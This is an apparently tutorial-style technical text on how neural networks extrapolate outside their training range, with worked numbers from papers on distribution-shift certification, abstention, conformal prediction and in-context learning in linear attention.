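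In one test of extrapolation, networks with and without a normalisation layer were trained on the smaller proteins in a dataset, then used to predict a structural measurement for the larger ones. The network with the layer explained 50% of the variance for the larger proteins, and the one without it explained 31%. On new proteins of sizes within the training range, the two differed by only one or two percentage points, so an ordinary test set would have given little reason to prefer either.

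A bounded prediction can still be wrong. If the true rule is a straight line, the ordinary ReLU network may continue the line correctly, while the normalised network's prediction levels off.

### Confidence far from the data

Straight-line extrapolation also affects classifiers. A typical classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between scores. Far out along a ray, each score of a ReLU network follows a straight line, so the class whose line has the largest slope gains an ever larger lead.

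For example, suppose the difference between two classes' scores equals the distance from the origin. The classifier gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73% at a distance of 1 and 99.995% at a distance of 10, even if all the training data were within a distance of 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction, under a mild condition on the slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, slows this rise but doesn't prevent it.

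The proof relies on inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that classifiers often become less confident on unfamiliar images. The same network could give a low-confidence prediction for a blurred photograph and a prediction with almost 100% confidence for an input whose values are a thousand times too large.

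A radial basis function network doesn't have this problem, because each hidden unit responds only to inputs near a particular point. Far from the data, all the units are close to zero, so every class gets almost the same probability. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data of image classifiers and penalised confident predictions on them. This also made the classifiers less confident on unrelated kinds of images, while their accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

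## Can more data settle what happens outside the sampled range?

If both the true rule and the model are linear, more data reduces the error at any distance from the sample, but the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows with the square of that distance. If the form of the rule is unknown, more examples from the same range may barely improve predictions outside it.

### The cost of distance when the model is right

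Suppose each label is w·x plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, and a linear unit without a bias fits n examples by least squares. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The fitted weights are then (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Since y is Xw plus the noise e, the fitted weights equal w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. The prediction at a new input x is therefore off by xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, which is zero on average and has the variance

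σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Doubling x quadruples this variance. Doubling the number of examples, with the same spread of inputs, roughly doubles XᵀX and halves the variance. The unit therefore needs four times as many examples to predict equally well at twice the distance.

With one input, the variance of the prediction at x is σ²x² divided by the sum of the squared training inputs. For 100 points spread evenly between −1 and 1, that sum is about 33, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.09σ at x = 0.5 and 1.7σ at x = 10. Reducing it to 0.1σ takes 30,000 examples at x = 10 and 3 million at x = 100. Placing half of the points at −1 and half at 1 would give the same accuracy with a third as many examples. A perceptron with ±1 weights and noiseless labels can recover its teacher exactly from a finite sample, but here some error in the slope always remains, and the prediction error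 it causes grows with distance.

The same formula applies to polynomials, whose inputs are the fixed features 1, x, x² and so on. A higher degree adds little error inside the range and a great deal outside it, even if the true rule is a straight line. The table gives approximate standard errors for 100 evenly spread points.

| Fitted polynomial | Standard error at x = 0.5 | Standard error at x = 2 | Examples needed for 0.1σ at x = 2 |
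|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0.13σ | 0.36σ | 1,300 |
| Degree 2 | 0.14σ | 1.3σ | 16,000 |
| Degree 3 | 0.18σ | 4.7σ | 220,000 |
| Degree 5 | 0.20σ | 64σ | 41 million |

These figures account for noise in the labels but not for a wrong model. Suppose the true rule is 2x + 0.01x² and the model is a line through the origin. As more data is added, the fitted slope approaches 2, so the line is off by at most 0.01 inside the sampled range. At x = 10 it is off by 1, and more examples from the sampled range would not reduce that error.

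### Two rules that agree inside the range

Aguilar and colleagues, in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculated how many examples it takes to notice a small difference between two rules. Their learner knows that one of the two produced the labels and only has to decide which. The rules differ by ε on the training distribution (the root-mean-square difference), and the labels contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Whatever method the learner uses, its chance of being right is, for at least one of the rules, no higher than

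Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The n labels form one point in n-dimensional space. Noise scatters this point around a centre set by the true rule, and the two rules' centres are typically √n · ε apart. The best guess is the rule whose centre is nearer to the point. This guess is wrong when the noise, measured along the line from the true rule's centre to the other, exceeds half the distance between them.

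For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the ceiling is 52% with 100 examples, 69% with 10,000 and 98% with 160,000. Enough data will therefore settle this question, but the number of examples needed grows as (σ/ε)², so reaching 98% with a difference ten times smaller would take 16 million. If the rules agree exactly inside the range, as 0 and max(0, x − 1) do between −1 and 1, the ceiling stays at 50% however many examples there are. The difference between the rules outside the range doesn't appear in the formula and can be arbitrarily large.

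A held-out test has the same limit, because its examples come from the same range. With the numbers above, the right rule has an expected squared error of 0.01 on held-out labels and the wrong one has 0.010001. Cross-validation only splits the same n examples differently, so it can't exceed the ceiling either.

Assuming that the rule is smooth and simple doesn't remove the problem. Aguilar and colleagues compare sin x with the first five terms of its power series, a polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π, the two differ by about 0.0016. With σ = 0.1, the ceiling is 53% for 100 examples, and raising it to 98% takes 62,500 examples. At x = 3π, outside that range, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

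### A few examples from past the boundary

An example helps to tell two rules apart in proportion to the square of their difference at that input. When ε is 0.001, one example at an input where the rules differ by 0.4 helps as much as 160,000 examples from the original range. If the difference grows with a slope of 1 beyond the boundary, that input is only 0.4 past it. The sine and its polynomial separate more slowly, but they already differ by 0.14 one unit past π, where nine examples help more than 62,500 from inside the range.

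A researcher who can't collect new data can still hold out the outermost examples for validation instead of random ones. Aguilar and colleagues tried both methods on data from a sine wave, with four candidate models: sine and cosine features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation selected the sine and cosine features in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Validation on a segment just past the training range selected the right features in all 300. The noise was low enough for the data to separate the candidates in principle, so the 56 mistakes came from cross-validation's less effective use of the data and aren't explained by the theorem.

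Adding examples outside the sampled range only extends that range. A rule could still match the sine up to the last example and then diverge from it.

### When the input features decide the prediction

In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained two copies of the same network, with five hidden layers of tanh units, on noiseless values of sin x between −π and π. One copy received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the copy given sin x and cos x still had an error of 0.3%, while the copy given x had an error of 155.9%, which is worse than always predicting zero.

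The sine and cosine features place x = 10 at the same point on a circle as x = −2.57, which is inside the training range, so the network no longer has to extrapolate. This is an easy case because one of the features is the answer. The approach also depends on the sine being the true rule. The same network's predictions were off by 99.8% when scored against the polynomial.

Large pretrained models with frozen weights behaved in the same way. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, had an error of 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given the sine and cosine. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model for time series, had an error of only 8.9% without the extra features and 1.0% with them. Its pretraining seems to bias it towards repeating patterns. When its data came from the polynomial, it still continued them roughly as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the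 sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

A model can have the right features and still extrapolate badly. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are nearly the same between 1 and 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. If the true rule is x², taking logarithms of both the input and the label makes it a straight line. Linear regression on noisy data transformed this way had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3% and TabPFN 85.4%. Unlike the sine and cosine, the logarithm leaves new inputs outside the training range, so the model must also continue in a straight line there.

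Real data gave a similar result. Aguilar and colleagues used 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars to predict the orbital periods of 481 more distant ones. According to Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. Linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.8% for the distant planets, while a neural network had an error of 60.9% when given the logarithms and 79.0% without them. For the planets close to their stars, the regression and the network given logarithms were almost equally accurate, with errors of 4.2% and 4.4%.

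Even with the right features and a suitable network, the sample must be large enough to cover the feature space. In a test with six periodic inputs and a target that combined all of them, a network given the exact sine and cosine features explained 70% of the variance after training on 4,096 examples and 99% after training on 15,625. In general, it needed somewhat more than 4ᵈ examples for d inputs. The results were nearly the same inside and outside the training range, because the features turned extrapolation into ordinary generalisation, which more data improves.

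Slightly wrong features are hard to detect from errors inside the sampled range. When the frequency of the sine and cosine was 10% too low, the network's error outside the range was about 30 times as large as with the exact frequency, but its error inside the range was no higher.

### What remains open with unlimited data

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, propose a measure of how much an assumption about the true function restricts its values outside the support of the training data. If the data determine the function perfectly on the support, the extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest possible difference, up to that distance from the support, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere on the support.

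The uncertainty is zero for linear functions and 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in size. In the five-point example, where slopes lie between −3 and 3, it is 55.2 at x = 10. If we know only that the function always increases, the uncertainty is infinite, because there is no limit on how steeply the function can rise just past the boundary.

An uncertainty of zero describes the case of unlimited data, so it doesn't give the size of the error after n examples. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) addresses this gap with an upper bound on the error that grows as a power of the distance from the training region. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) gives a different kind of bound, for signals made of a limited number of sine waves. If a model with equally few waves fits such a signal well between −1 and 1,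 the theorem limits its error up to one unit beyond either end. The result covers one-hidden-layer networks with sine activations, but only if the true signal has this form too.

### Very smooth functions

A holomorphic function is one that extends smoothly to complex inputs, and near every point it equals a convergent power series. Its values on any interval, however short, determine its values everywhere else. Two different holomorphic functions therefore can't agree exactly over the whole training range, but they can agree very closely, as the sine and its polynomial do.

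This makes extrapolation in one dimension possible but unstable. A polynomial of degree k, fitted between −1 and 1, can magnify errors by a factor of up to about k · ζᵏ at a distance ω from the centre, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). At ω = 2, ζ is 3.7, so each extra degree multiplies the error by roughly 3.7, as it does at the higher degrees in the table above. Polynomial fits are guaranteed to approach the true function at ω only if the function is smooth over a large enough region of complex numbers. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x but infinite at x = √−1, so the guarantee extends only to about x = 1.41, however much noiseless data there is.

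Adcock and colleagues found that extrapolation can be more stable when there are many inputs and their influence on the function steadily diminishes. On a suitable box larger than the training range, the largest error is at most of the order of

(n / log⁴n)^(1 − 1/p),

plus a term for errors in the labels. The number p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the influence of later inputs falls faster. For p = 1/2, the error falls roughly as 1/n. If the box is larger by the same factor in every coordinate, this is also the rate inside the original range, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

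The size of the box depends on how smooth the function is. For p = 1/2, a function that is holomorphic out to eight times the training range, in all inputs at once, has a guaranteed box only 1.25 times as wide as that range. With 100 inputs, however, the training range takes up less than a billionth of that box, so nearly every test input lies outside the training range. For inputs with very little influence, the box can be much wider.

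The theorem is far from practical. The factor log⁴n is so large that n/log⁴n is only 1.4 for 10,000 examples and 27 for a million. The method would have to try an enormous number of polynomials, and the version for neural networks uses tanh networks built to imitate them. More data also can't overcome errors in the labels. If each label may be off by up to 0.001, the best guarantee for p = 1/2 is an error of the order of 0.01, whatever the sample size. In experiments, however, an ordinary network that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing kept improving outside its training range as the sample grew, although more slowly than inside it.

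### Guarantees for every input in a chosen set

Winckelman and Foucart (2026), in *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization*, ask for a guarantee on the largest error over a whole set of inputs, such as all numbers between −1 and 10. Their guarantee depends on a number η. For any two models in a class, compare their largest difference anywhere in the set with their largest difference at the training inputs. The largest value that this ratio can take is η. The largest error of a fitted model is then at most

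(1 + η) · A + η · (T + N),

where A is the smallest error that any model in the class could achieve over the set, T is the largest training error and N is the largest error in the labels. There is no probability in this statement, and it holds for any true rule that is continuous.

For ordinary ReLU networks, η is infinite whenever the set reaches outside the convex hull of the training inputs, because a hidden unit can be zero at every training input and start to rise just past the last one. Neither more examples from the same range nor the usual limits on weight size change this. Winckelman and Foucart also prove that with two hidden units the same problem occurs between the training inputs.

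Restricting the positions of the breakpoints solves the problem for networks with one input. The training inputs are sorted and grouped into pairs, and the network may have one breakpoint in each gap between neighbouring pairs and none elsewhere. Each pair then lies on a single straight piece and determines its slope. On an evenly spaced grid that covers the whole set, η is 3 regardless of the number of examples.

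Outside the sampled range, this guarantee gets worse with more data. Suppose the training inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and the set extends to 10. With 20 examples, η is 172, and with 200 it is 1,792. If the labels are off by up to 0.01, these errors add 1.7 to the bound with 20 examples and 18 with 200. The last straight piece may depend on only the last two examples, which are closer together in the larger sample, so a small error in either label tilts the line more. A straight line fitted to all the examples doesn't have this weakness. When training inputs are too close together, Winckelman and Foucart recommend using a smaller class of networks or dropping some points.

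More data helps inside the sampled range because it narrows the gaps between samples. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) shows that for smooth functions on an interval, the worst-case error falls at the best possible rate if the largest distance from any input to its nearest sample shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. If the interval extends to 10 but all the samples are between −1 and 1, this distance is at least 9 however many samples there are.

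### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Noise makes extrapolation harder in all of these cases, but Shen and Meinshausen describe a case where it helps. The usual model of a noisy label is g(x) + noise. They consider g(x + noise) instead, which adds the noise to the input before applying the nonlinear function g. A training example with x = 1 and noise of 0.5 then has the label g(1.5), even if no training input is above 1.

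Suppose g always increases and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median label at x is g(x), and the 90th percentile is g(x + 0.64), so the 90th-percentile curve is the median curve shifted left by 0.64. Comparing the two curves inside the training range gives the size of the shift, and the 90th percentile at x = 1 then gives g(1.64).

Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and the noise can take arbitrarily large values, the distribution of labels on the support determines the distribution everywhere. With noise added after g, the same assumptions leave the uncertainty infinite. Ordinary regression can't use this information because it estimates only the average label. Their method, engression, trains a network that receives x and a random number u and produces a random label, f(x, u). It minimises the average of

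|y − f(x, u)| − ½ |f(x, u) − f(x, u′)|,

where u′ is a second, independent random number. The first term pulls the network's outputs towards the observed labels, and the second rewards variety among the outputs. The average is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the real labels.

More data extends the reach of this method, but slowly. Among 1,000 examples near x = 1, the largest noise value is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives information about g up to roughly x = 2.6. A million examples extend this to about 3.4. Reaching x = 10 would take a noise value of 18 standard deviations, which practically never occurs. Predictions farther out require assuming a more specific form for g. For quadratic models, Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression's error outside the support goes to zero as the sample grows. The guarantees in *Theoretical Analysis of Engression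 and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) cover finite samples for more general networks, but they concern error averaged over the training distribution, so they don't bound the extrapolation error.

In a test on air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one pollutant from another after training only on the lowest quarter of the input values. They trained networks with three to nine layers, ten times each. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted moderately, while those of ordinary regression varied widely between runs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) applies the same idea to combinations of inputs, such as two drugs. With noise of this kind and a suitable form for the interaction, data in which only one input varies at a time determine the response to combinations absent from training.

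Data from inside the range can only partly show whether the noise acts before the nonlinearity. If it does, the labels should scatter more where g is steep. But noise added after the nonlinearity could happen to be larger where g is steep. The labels would then look the same inside the range but contain no information about g beyond it.

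## When can predictions on a changed distribution be certified?

Guarantees outside the sampled range usually depend on assumptions about the form of the rule. In practice, unlabelled inputs from the place of use are often available too, and combining them with the labelled training examples can sometimes be enough to prove that the error in use will be low. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. A hospital has its own recent scans, but perhaps no diagnoses for them.

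### A bound with two awkward terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical result. For any classifier h from a given class,

error in use ≤ generalisation error + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on the training distribution and how often they disagree in use. λ is the smallest value that a single classifier in the class can achieve for the sum of its error on the training distribution and its error in use.

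The proof compares h with h*, the classifier whose errors in training and in use add up to λ. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree in use. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most D, and their disagreement rate in training is at most the sum of their errors in training. The error of h in use is therefore at most its error in training plus D plus λ.

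Calculating λ requires labels from the distribution on which the network will be used. If the labelling rule has changed, λ may be large, and unlabelled inputs don't reveal this.

D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but the estimate needs a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of 50 and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 1.26 at 95% confidence, so the bound is useless. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 requires about 2.5 million inputs from each. Estimating D also requires finding the pair of classifiers with the largest difference, which is computationally intractable for most classes. If the search misses this pair, the estimate of D will be too small and the bound may be false.

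Even the exact value of D can be far too pessimistic. Suppose training inputs have two normally distributed components, and the teacher outputs the sign of the first. In use, every input lies within 5° of the positive first axis. A student whose boundary is off by 1° labels all of these inputs correctly. But two perceptrons with boundaries along the edges of this cone disagree on every input inside it and on only 5.6% of training inputs, so D is at least 94%. D is this large because it includes pairs of classifiers that the training data have already ruled out.

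### Accept with a guarantee, or reject

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid calculating D by allowing the learner to refuse. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the place of use. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error in use is at most ε.
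- Completeness: if the input distribution has not changed, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. The definition doesn't require the learner to accept harmless shifts, although a good learner will accept many of them.

The training inputs must have a known kind of distribution, such as a normal one, but the test inputs may have any distribution. In the simplest version, a single classifier in the class must also label all training and test inputs correctly, so that λ is zero.

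For a perceptron without a bias and normally distributed training inputs, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Set a tolerance of ε′ = ε^(3/2)/(10√d).
2. Train a perceptron on enough examples that its weight vector ŵ, scaled to length 1, is within ε′ of the teacher's.
3. For each unlabelled input, find the largest and smallest weighted sums that any weight vector of length 1 within ε′ of ŵ can produce. If their signs differ, the label is open.
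4. Reject if more than 3ε/4 of the labels are open. Otherwise, accept and output ŵ.

The teacher is among the weight vectors considered in step 3, so the student agrees with the teacher on every input whose label is not open. The remaining ε/4 allows for the difference between the sample and the distribution it came from. A label is open only if its input lies within an angle of about ε′ of the student's boundary. Few normally distributed inputs lie that close, so the learner accepts when the distribution has not changed.

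For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional, the permitted error is 10%, and training has fixed the direction of the boundary to within 1°. If the test inputs all lie within 5° of ŵ and are a thousand times as large as the training inputs, they are far outside the training range, but the learner accepts because none of them is near the boundary. If the test inputs are instead spread evenly within 2° of the boundary, half of them are within 1° of it. Training doesn't determine the labels of that half, so the learner rejects. If the boundary is off by the full 1°, the student mislabels a quarter of all the test inputs.

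### What the certificate costs

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs (d/ε)^(3/2) labelled examples and d/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled ones. For d = 100 inputs and an error of ε = 10%, that is about 32,000 labelled and 1,100 unlabelled examples. Ordinary generalisation needs on the order of d/ε labelled examples, or 1,000 in this case. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

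The number of examples needed depends heavily on the constants. In this example the tolerance is about 0.0003, which corresponds to a generalisation error of 0.01%. The maximum-margin student's error is about 0.500/α, so it needs roughly 500,000 examples to reach 0.01%, but only 500 to reach 10%. The tolerance in the proof is stricter than necessary for normally distributed inputs, though. A tolerance of 0.006 would leave about 5% of the labels open if nothing had changed, which is below the 7.5% limit, and would require only about 26,000 examples.

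The test can also reject shifts that do little harm. Suppose the tolerance is 0.006 and the inputs in use vary a tenth as much along ŵ as the training inputs did. Nearly half of the labels are then open, so the learner rejects the shift, but the student's error would be at most about 2%. For each open label, some weight vector within the tolerance gets it wrong, but no single one of these vectors gets them all wrong.

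Klivans and colleagues use a less direct test when no perceptron labels everything correctly. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar test for a distribution that doesn't change. This second test cuts the input space into slices of thickness θ parallel to the student's boundary, where θ is the largest angle by which the boundary may be off. An input in the ith slice can be on the wrong side of the true boundary only if it extends at least about i units in the direction of the tilt. The test checks that no slice contains too many inputs and that the inputs in each slice don't vary too much in the other directions. If both checks pass, at most a fraction of order 1/i² of the inputs in the ith slice can be on the wrong side. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, the total error is at most of order θ.

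With this second approach, the guaranteed error is a constant times λ, plus ε. The proof needs about d⁴/(ε²δ) unlabelled examples, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a network with 100 inputs (d = 100) and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10¹¹ examples, even without the constant factor in the sample bound.

Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If the inputs stay the same but every label is reversed after training, the learner receives the same data as if nothing had changed, so it must accept. A classifier that was more accurate in training will then make more errors in use.

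Adding a bias makes certification harder, because the boundary may be so far from the centre that all the training examples have the same label and the learner can't infer the boundary's direction from them. The learner then checks whether certain averages over the new inputs, such as those of their squares and products, match the values for a normal distribution. If they do, few inputs can lie far out in any direction, so the learner can safely predict the same label everywhere. The running time grows as d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε).

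For some classes, certification is much harder than learning. If the positive examples fill an unknown convex region in d dimensions, an ordinary learner needs time that grows roughly as 2^(√d), ignoring its dependence on the error. Klivans and colleagues proved that certification needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples, labelled or unlabelled, when d is large.

### Networks with a hidden layer

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks with numerical outputs. Its algorithm, a form of kernel regression, is competitive with the best network of a given kind. The running time in the table holds when the training inputs, weights and labels are bounded and the training distribution satisfies a condition that rules out rare, extreme feature values.

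| Kind of network | Growth of the running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU unit | Polynomial in d, exponential in 1/ε |
| Deeper networks with smooth or bent activations of limited slope | Polynomial in d, exponential in 1/ε, with an exponent that also grows with width and depth |

The algorithm draws reference inputs from both the training distribution and the changed one, and uses the similarity to each reference input as a feature. It then fits a weighted sum of these features to the training labels. The difference between this fit and a function that would do well on both distributions is also approximately a weighted sum of the features. This difference is small on the training distribution if both functions fit the labels well there.

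The algorithm then checks, on fresh inputs, whether any weighted sum of the features has a noticeably larger average square in use than in training. If none does, the difference must also be small in use, so the algorithm accepts. The check has to cover all weighted sums at once because nobody knows which one is the true difference.

This version also rejects if even one new input exceeds the size limit for the training inputs. It can certify new combinations of familiar values, but not an input of 200 after training on inputs between −3 and 3. The perceptron's test can accept much larger inputs because a perceptron's label depends only on an input's direction.

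The method runs in polynomial time but isn't practical. The number of fresh inputs in the proof grows at least as fast as 1/ε¹², which is already 10¹² for ε = 0.1.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also proved that some assumption about the labels on the changed distribution is necessary. Suppose the rule is linear with a weight vector no longer than 1, and every training input and label is zero. On the changed distribution, one input in a million is a vector of length 1,000, and the rest are zero. A linear rule fits the data whether the long input's label is 1,000 or 0. A learner that sees 1,000 unlabelled inputs from this distribution has a 99.9% chance of seeing only zeros, in which case it detects no change and has to accept.

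A prediction of 500 for the long input is off by 500 whichever label is right, which adds 500² divided by a million, or 0.25, to the average squared error. Any other prediction does worse for one of the two labels. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the long input could be rarer and longer still. Limiting the average squared label is therefore not enough, but limiting the labels themselves, or the average of a higher power such as the fourth, is.

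### Abstaining on individual inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the classifier abstain on individual inputs, so that a few strange ones don't make it reject a whole batch and lose its good predictions on the rest. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h and then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search until no remaining classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the new inputs.

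For example, suppose the positive examples form an unknown interval, and the training data contain positives from 2 to 5 and negatives at 1 and 7. The left end of the interval is somewhere between 1 and 2, and the right end is between 5 and 7. If many new inputs fall in these gaps, Goldwasser and colleagues' method abstains on them. It still predicts elsewhere, and labels 100 negative because no interval that fits the data contains it.

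With n labelled examples and n unlabelled inputs, the method abstains on at most a fraction e of the training distribution and makes errors on at most a fraction 2e of the inputs it receives in use, where e is about √(8v ln(2n)/n) and v is the VC dimension. For v = 50, reaching e = 0.1 takes about 560,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs. Without a shift, the classical VC bound for an exact fit to the training data guarantees at most 10% error from about 13,900 examples. The need for more examples under a shift is partly unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the sum of the abstention and error rates can't fall faster than √(v/n).

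The guarantee puts no fixed limit on how often the classifier abstains on new inputs. If these have no overlap with the training distribution, it may abstain on all of them. The guarantee also requires the true rule to belong to the class and to stay the same. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier in the class, which can be infeasible for neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the classifier can abstain more often for some groups of people than for others, and they recommend collecting more diverse training data in such cases.

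The method needs the new inputs before it can determine where to abstain. Otherwise, an adversary could find one input that the classifier mislabels and submit it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters. They also trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simple variant of their method was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were adversarial or upper-case.

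### Conformal prediction with reweighted errors

Conformal prediction gives a range of possible labels instead of abstaining. Its simplest form measures a trained model's errors on a separate set of labelled examples, called the calibration set. If 90% of these errors are smaller than 2, the predicted range for a new input is the model's output plus or minus 2. When the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, this range contains the true label about 90% of the time, however accurate the model is.

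*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts conformal prediction to a changed input distribution. It weights each calibration error by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the error's input is in use divided by how common it was in training.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 younger patients, whose errors are all below 1, and 20 older ones, whose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Without weights, the 90% range is ±2. If 80% of the patients the model is used on are older, this range contains the true label only 60% of the time. Weighting each calibration error by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.25 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, widens the range to ±3.5 and restores 90% coverage, apart from a small correction for the finite sample.

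The correction works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. If older patients also respond differently at the new hospital, the range may be wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) also assume that the likelihood ratio is known. This ratio can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

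Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example this is 100²/325, so the 100 patients count as only about 31. For an input outside the support of the training distribution, no calibration error is relevant, so the method can guarantee only a range that includes every possible label.

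The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set may do worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular set that a user has. In one example, the likelihood ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. But the region must contain only about 0.05% of the training inputs, so the rule of thumb reduces the effective size by only a sixth.

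Conformal prediction works with any model, including a large network that nobody can analyse. Abstention needs a class that contains the true rule, but not the likelihood ratio.

### Why agreement between models is not a certificate

People often use simpler warning signs. They distrust a prediction if several trained networks disagree on it or if the input is far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* reports an experiment in which both signs were misleading.

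Marinho Rocha and colleagues used the rule sin(x² + y²) and 1,200 training points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, then tested predictions at distances between 2.2 and 4. The sine repeats every 2π, so some distant points have the same label as points in the training range. At a distance of 3, for example, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is within the 1 to 4.84 range of x² + y² in training. At a distance of 2.5, subtracting 2π from 6.25 gives −0.03, which is outside that range. For someone who knows the rule's period, the training data determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries.

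On the distant queries, an ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the determined ones and 4.21 on the others, although the true values stay between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error, so they appeared much more reliable than they were.

The determined queries were also farther from the nearest training point, at an average distance of 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the undetermined queries. In a randomly chosen pair of one determined and one undetermined query, the determined one is farther away 69% of the time and produces more disagreement 67% of the time. Distance and disagreement therefore both tend to rank the queries in the wrong order when used to judge which ones the data determine.

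Distance was still a useful warning for users of the ensemble, because the networks were wrong about the determined queries too, and abstaining there would have prevented errors. Distance was misleading only about what a learner with the right rule could have predicted. The result also depends on a rule chosen so that familiar values return farther out, which many rules don't do.

A program that searched through formulas found sin(x² + y²) and predicted the determined queries almost exactly. Without sine in its list of operations, the best formula fitted the noiseless training data poorly, which was a useful warning. The warning would be weaker if the labels were noisy or if a wrong formula happened to fit closely.

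In another test, the rule was 1 divided by the squared distance from the origin. At distances not seen in training, an ordinary ensemble of ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, and its disagreement was only 9% of that. The networks all continued in similar straight lines, so they gave similar wrong answers. Rejectron searches the whole class for a classifier that fits the training data but disagrees, so agreement among the few networks that training happened to produce would not count as evidence.

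## Do the results carry over to transformers and deployed AI systems?

Most large AI models are transformers, many-layered networks that process text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. Nobody can calculate how many examples such a model needs, but theorists can do so for a simplified version of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the sequence.

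### Learning a rule from the prompt

A language model can often translate a sentence after reading a few sample translations in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a version in which every rule is linear. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and labels that follow yᵢ = w·xᵢ plus noise, and then a new input x whose label the layer has to predict. The weights w, called the task, change from prompt to prompt, so the layer has to infer them from the pairs. Apart from a minor term, its prediction is

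x·Γv,

where v is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the pairs and Γ is a d × d table of trained weights. The average v is a distorted version of w, because it exaggerates directions in which the inputs vary more. Γ learns to undo the distortion. The prediction is a weighted sum of products, each of one coordinate of x and one of v, so the layer amounts to a linear unit with d² inputs.

Lu and colleagues found how three quantities must grow with d for the layer to learn the general method. The table ignores constant factors.

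| Quantity | Grows in proportion to | With 100 inputs | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in each prompt | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| Distinct tasks in training | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training prompts | d² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

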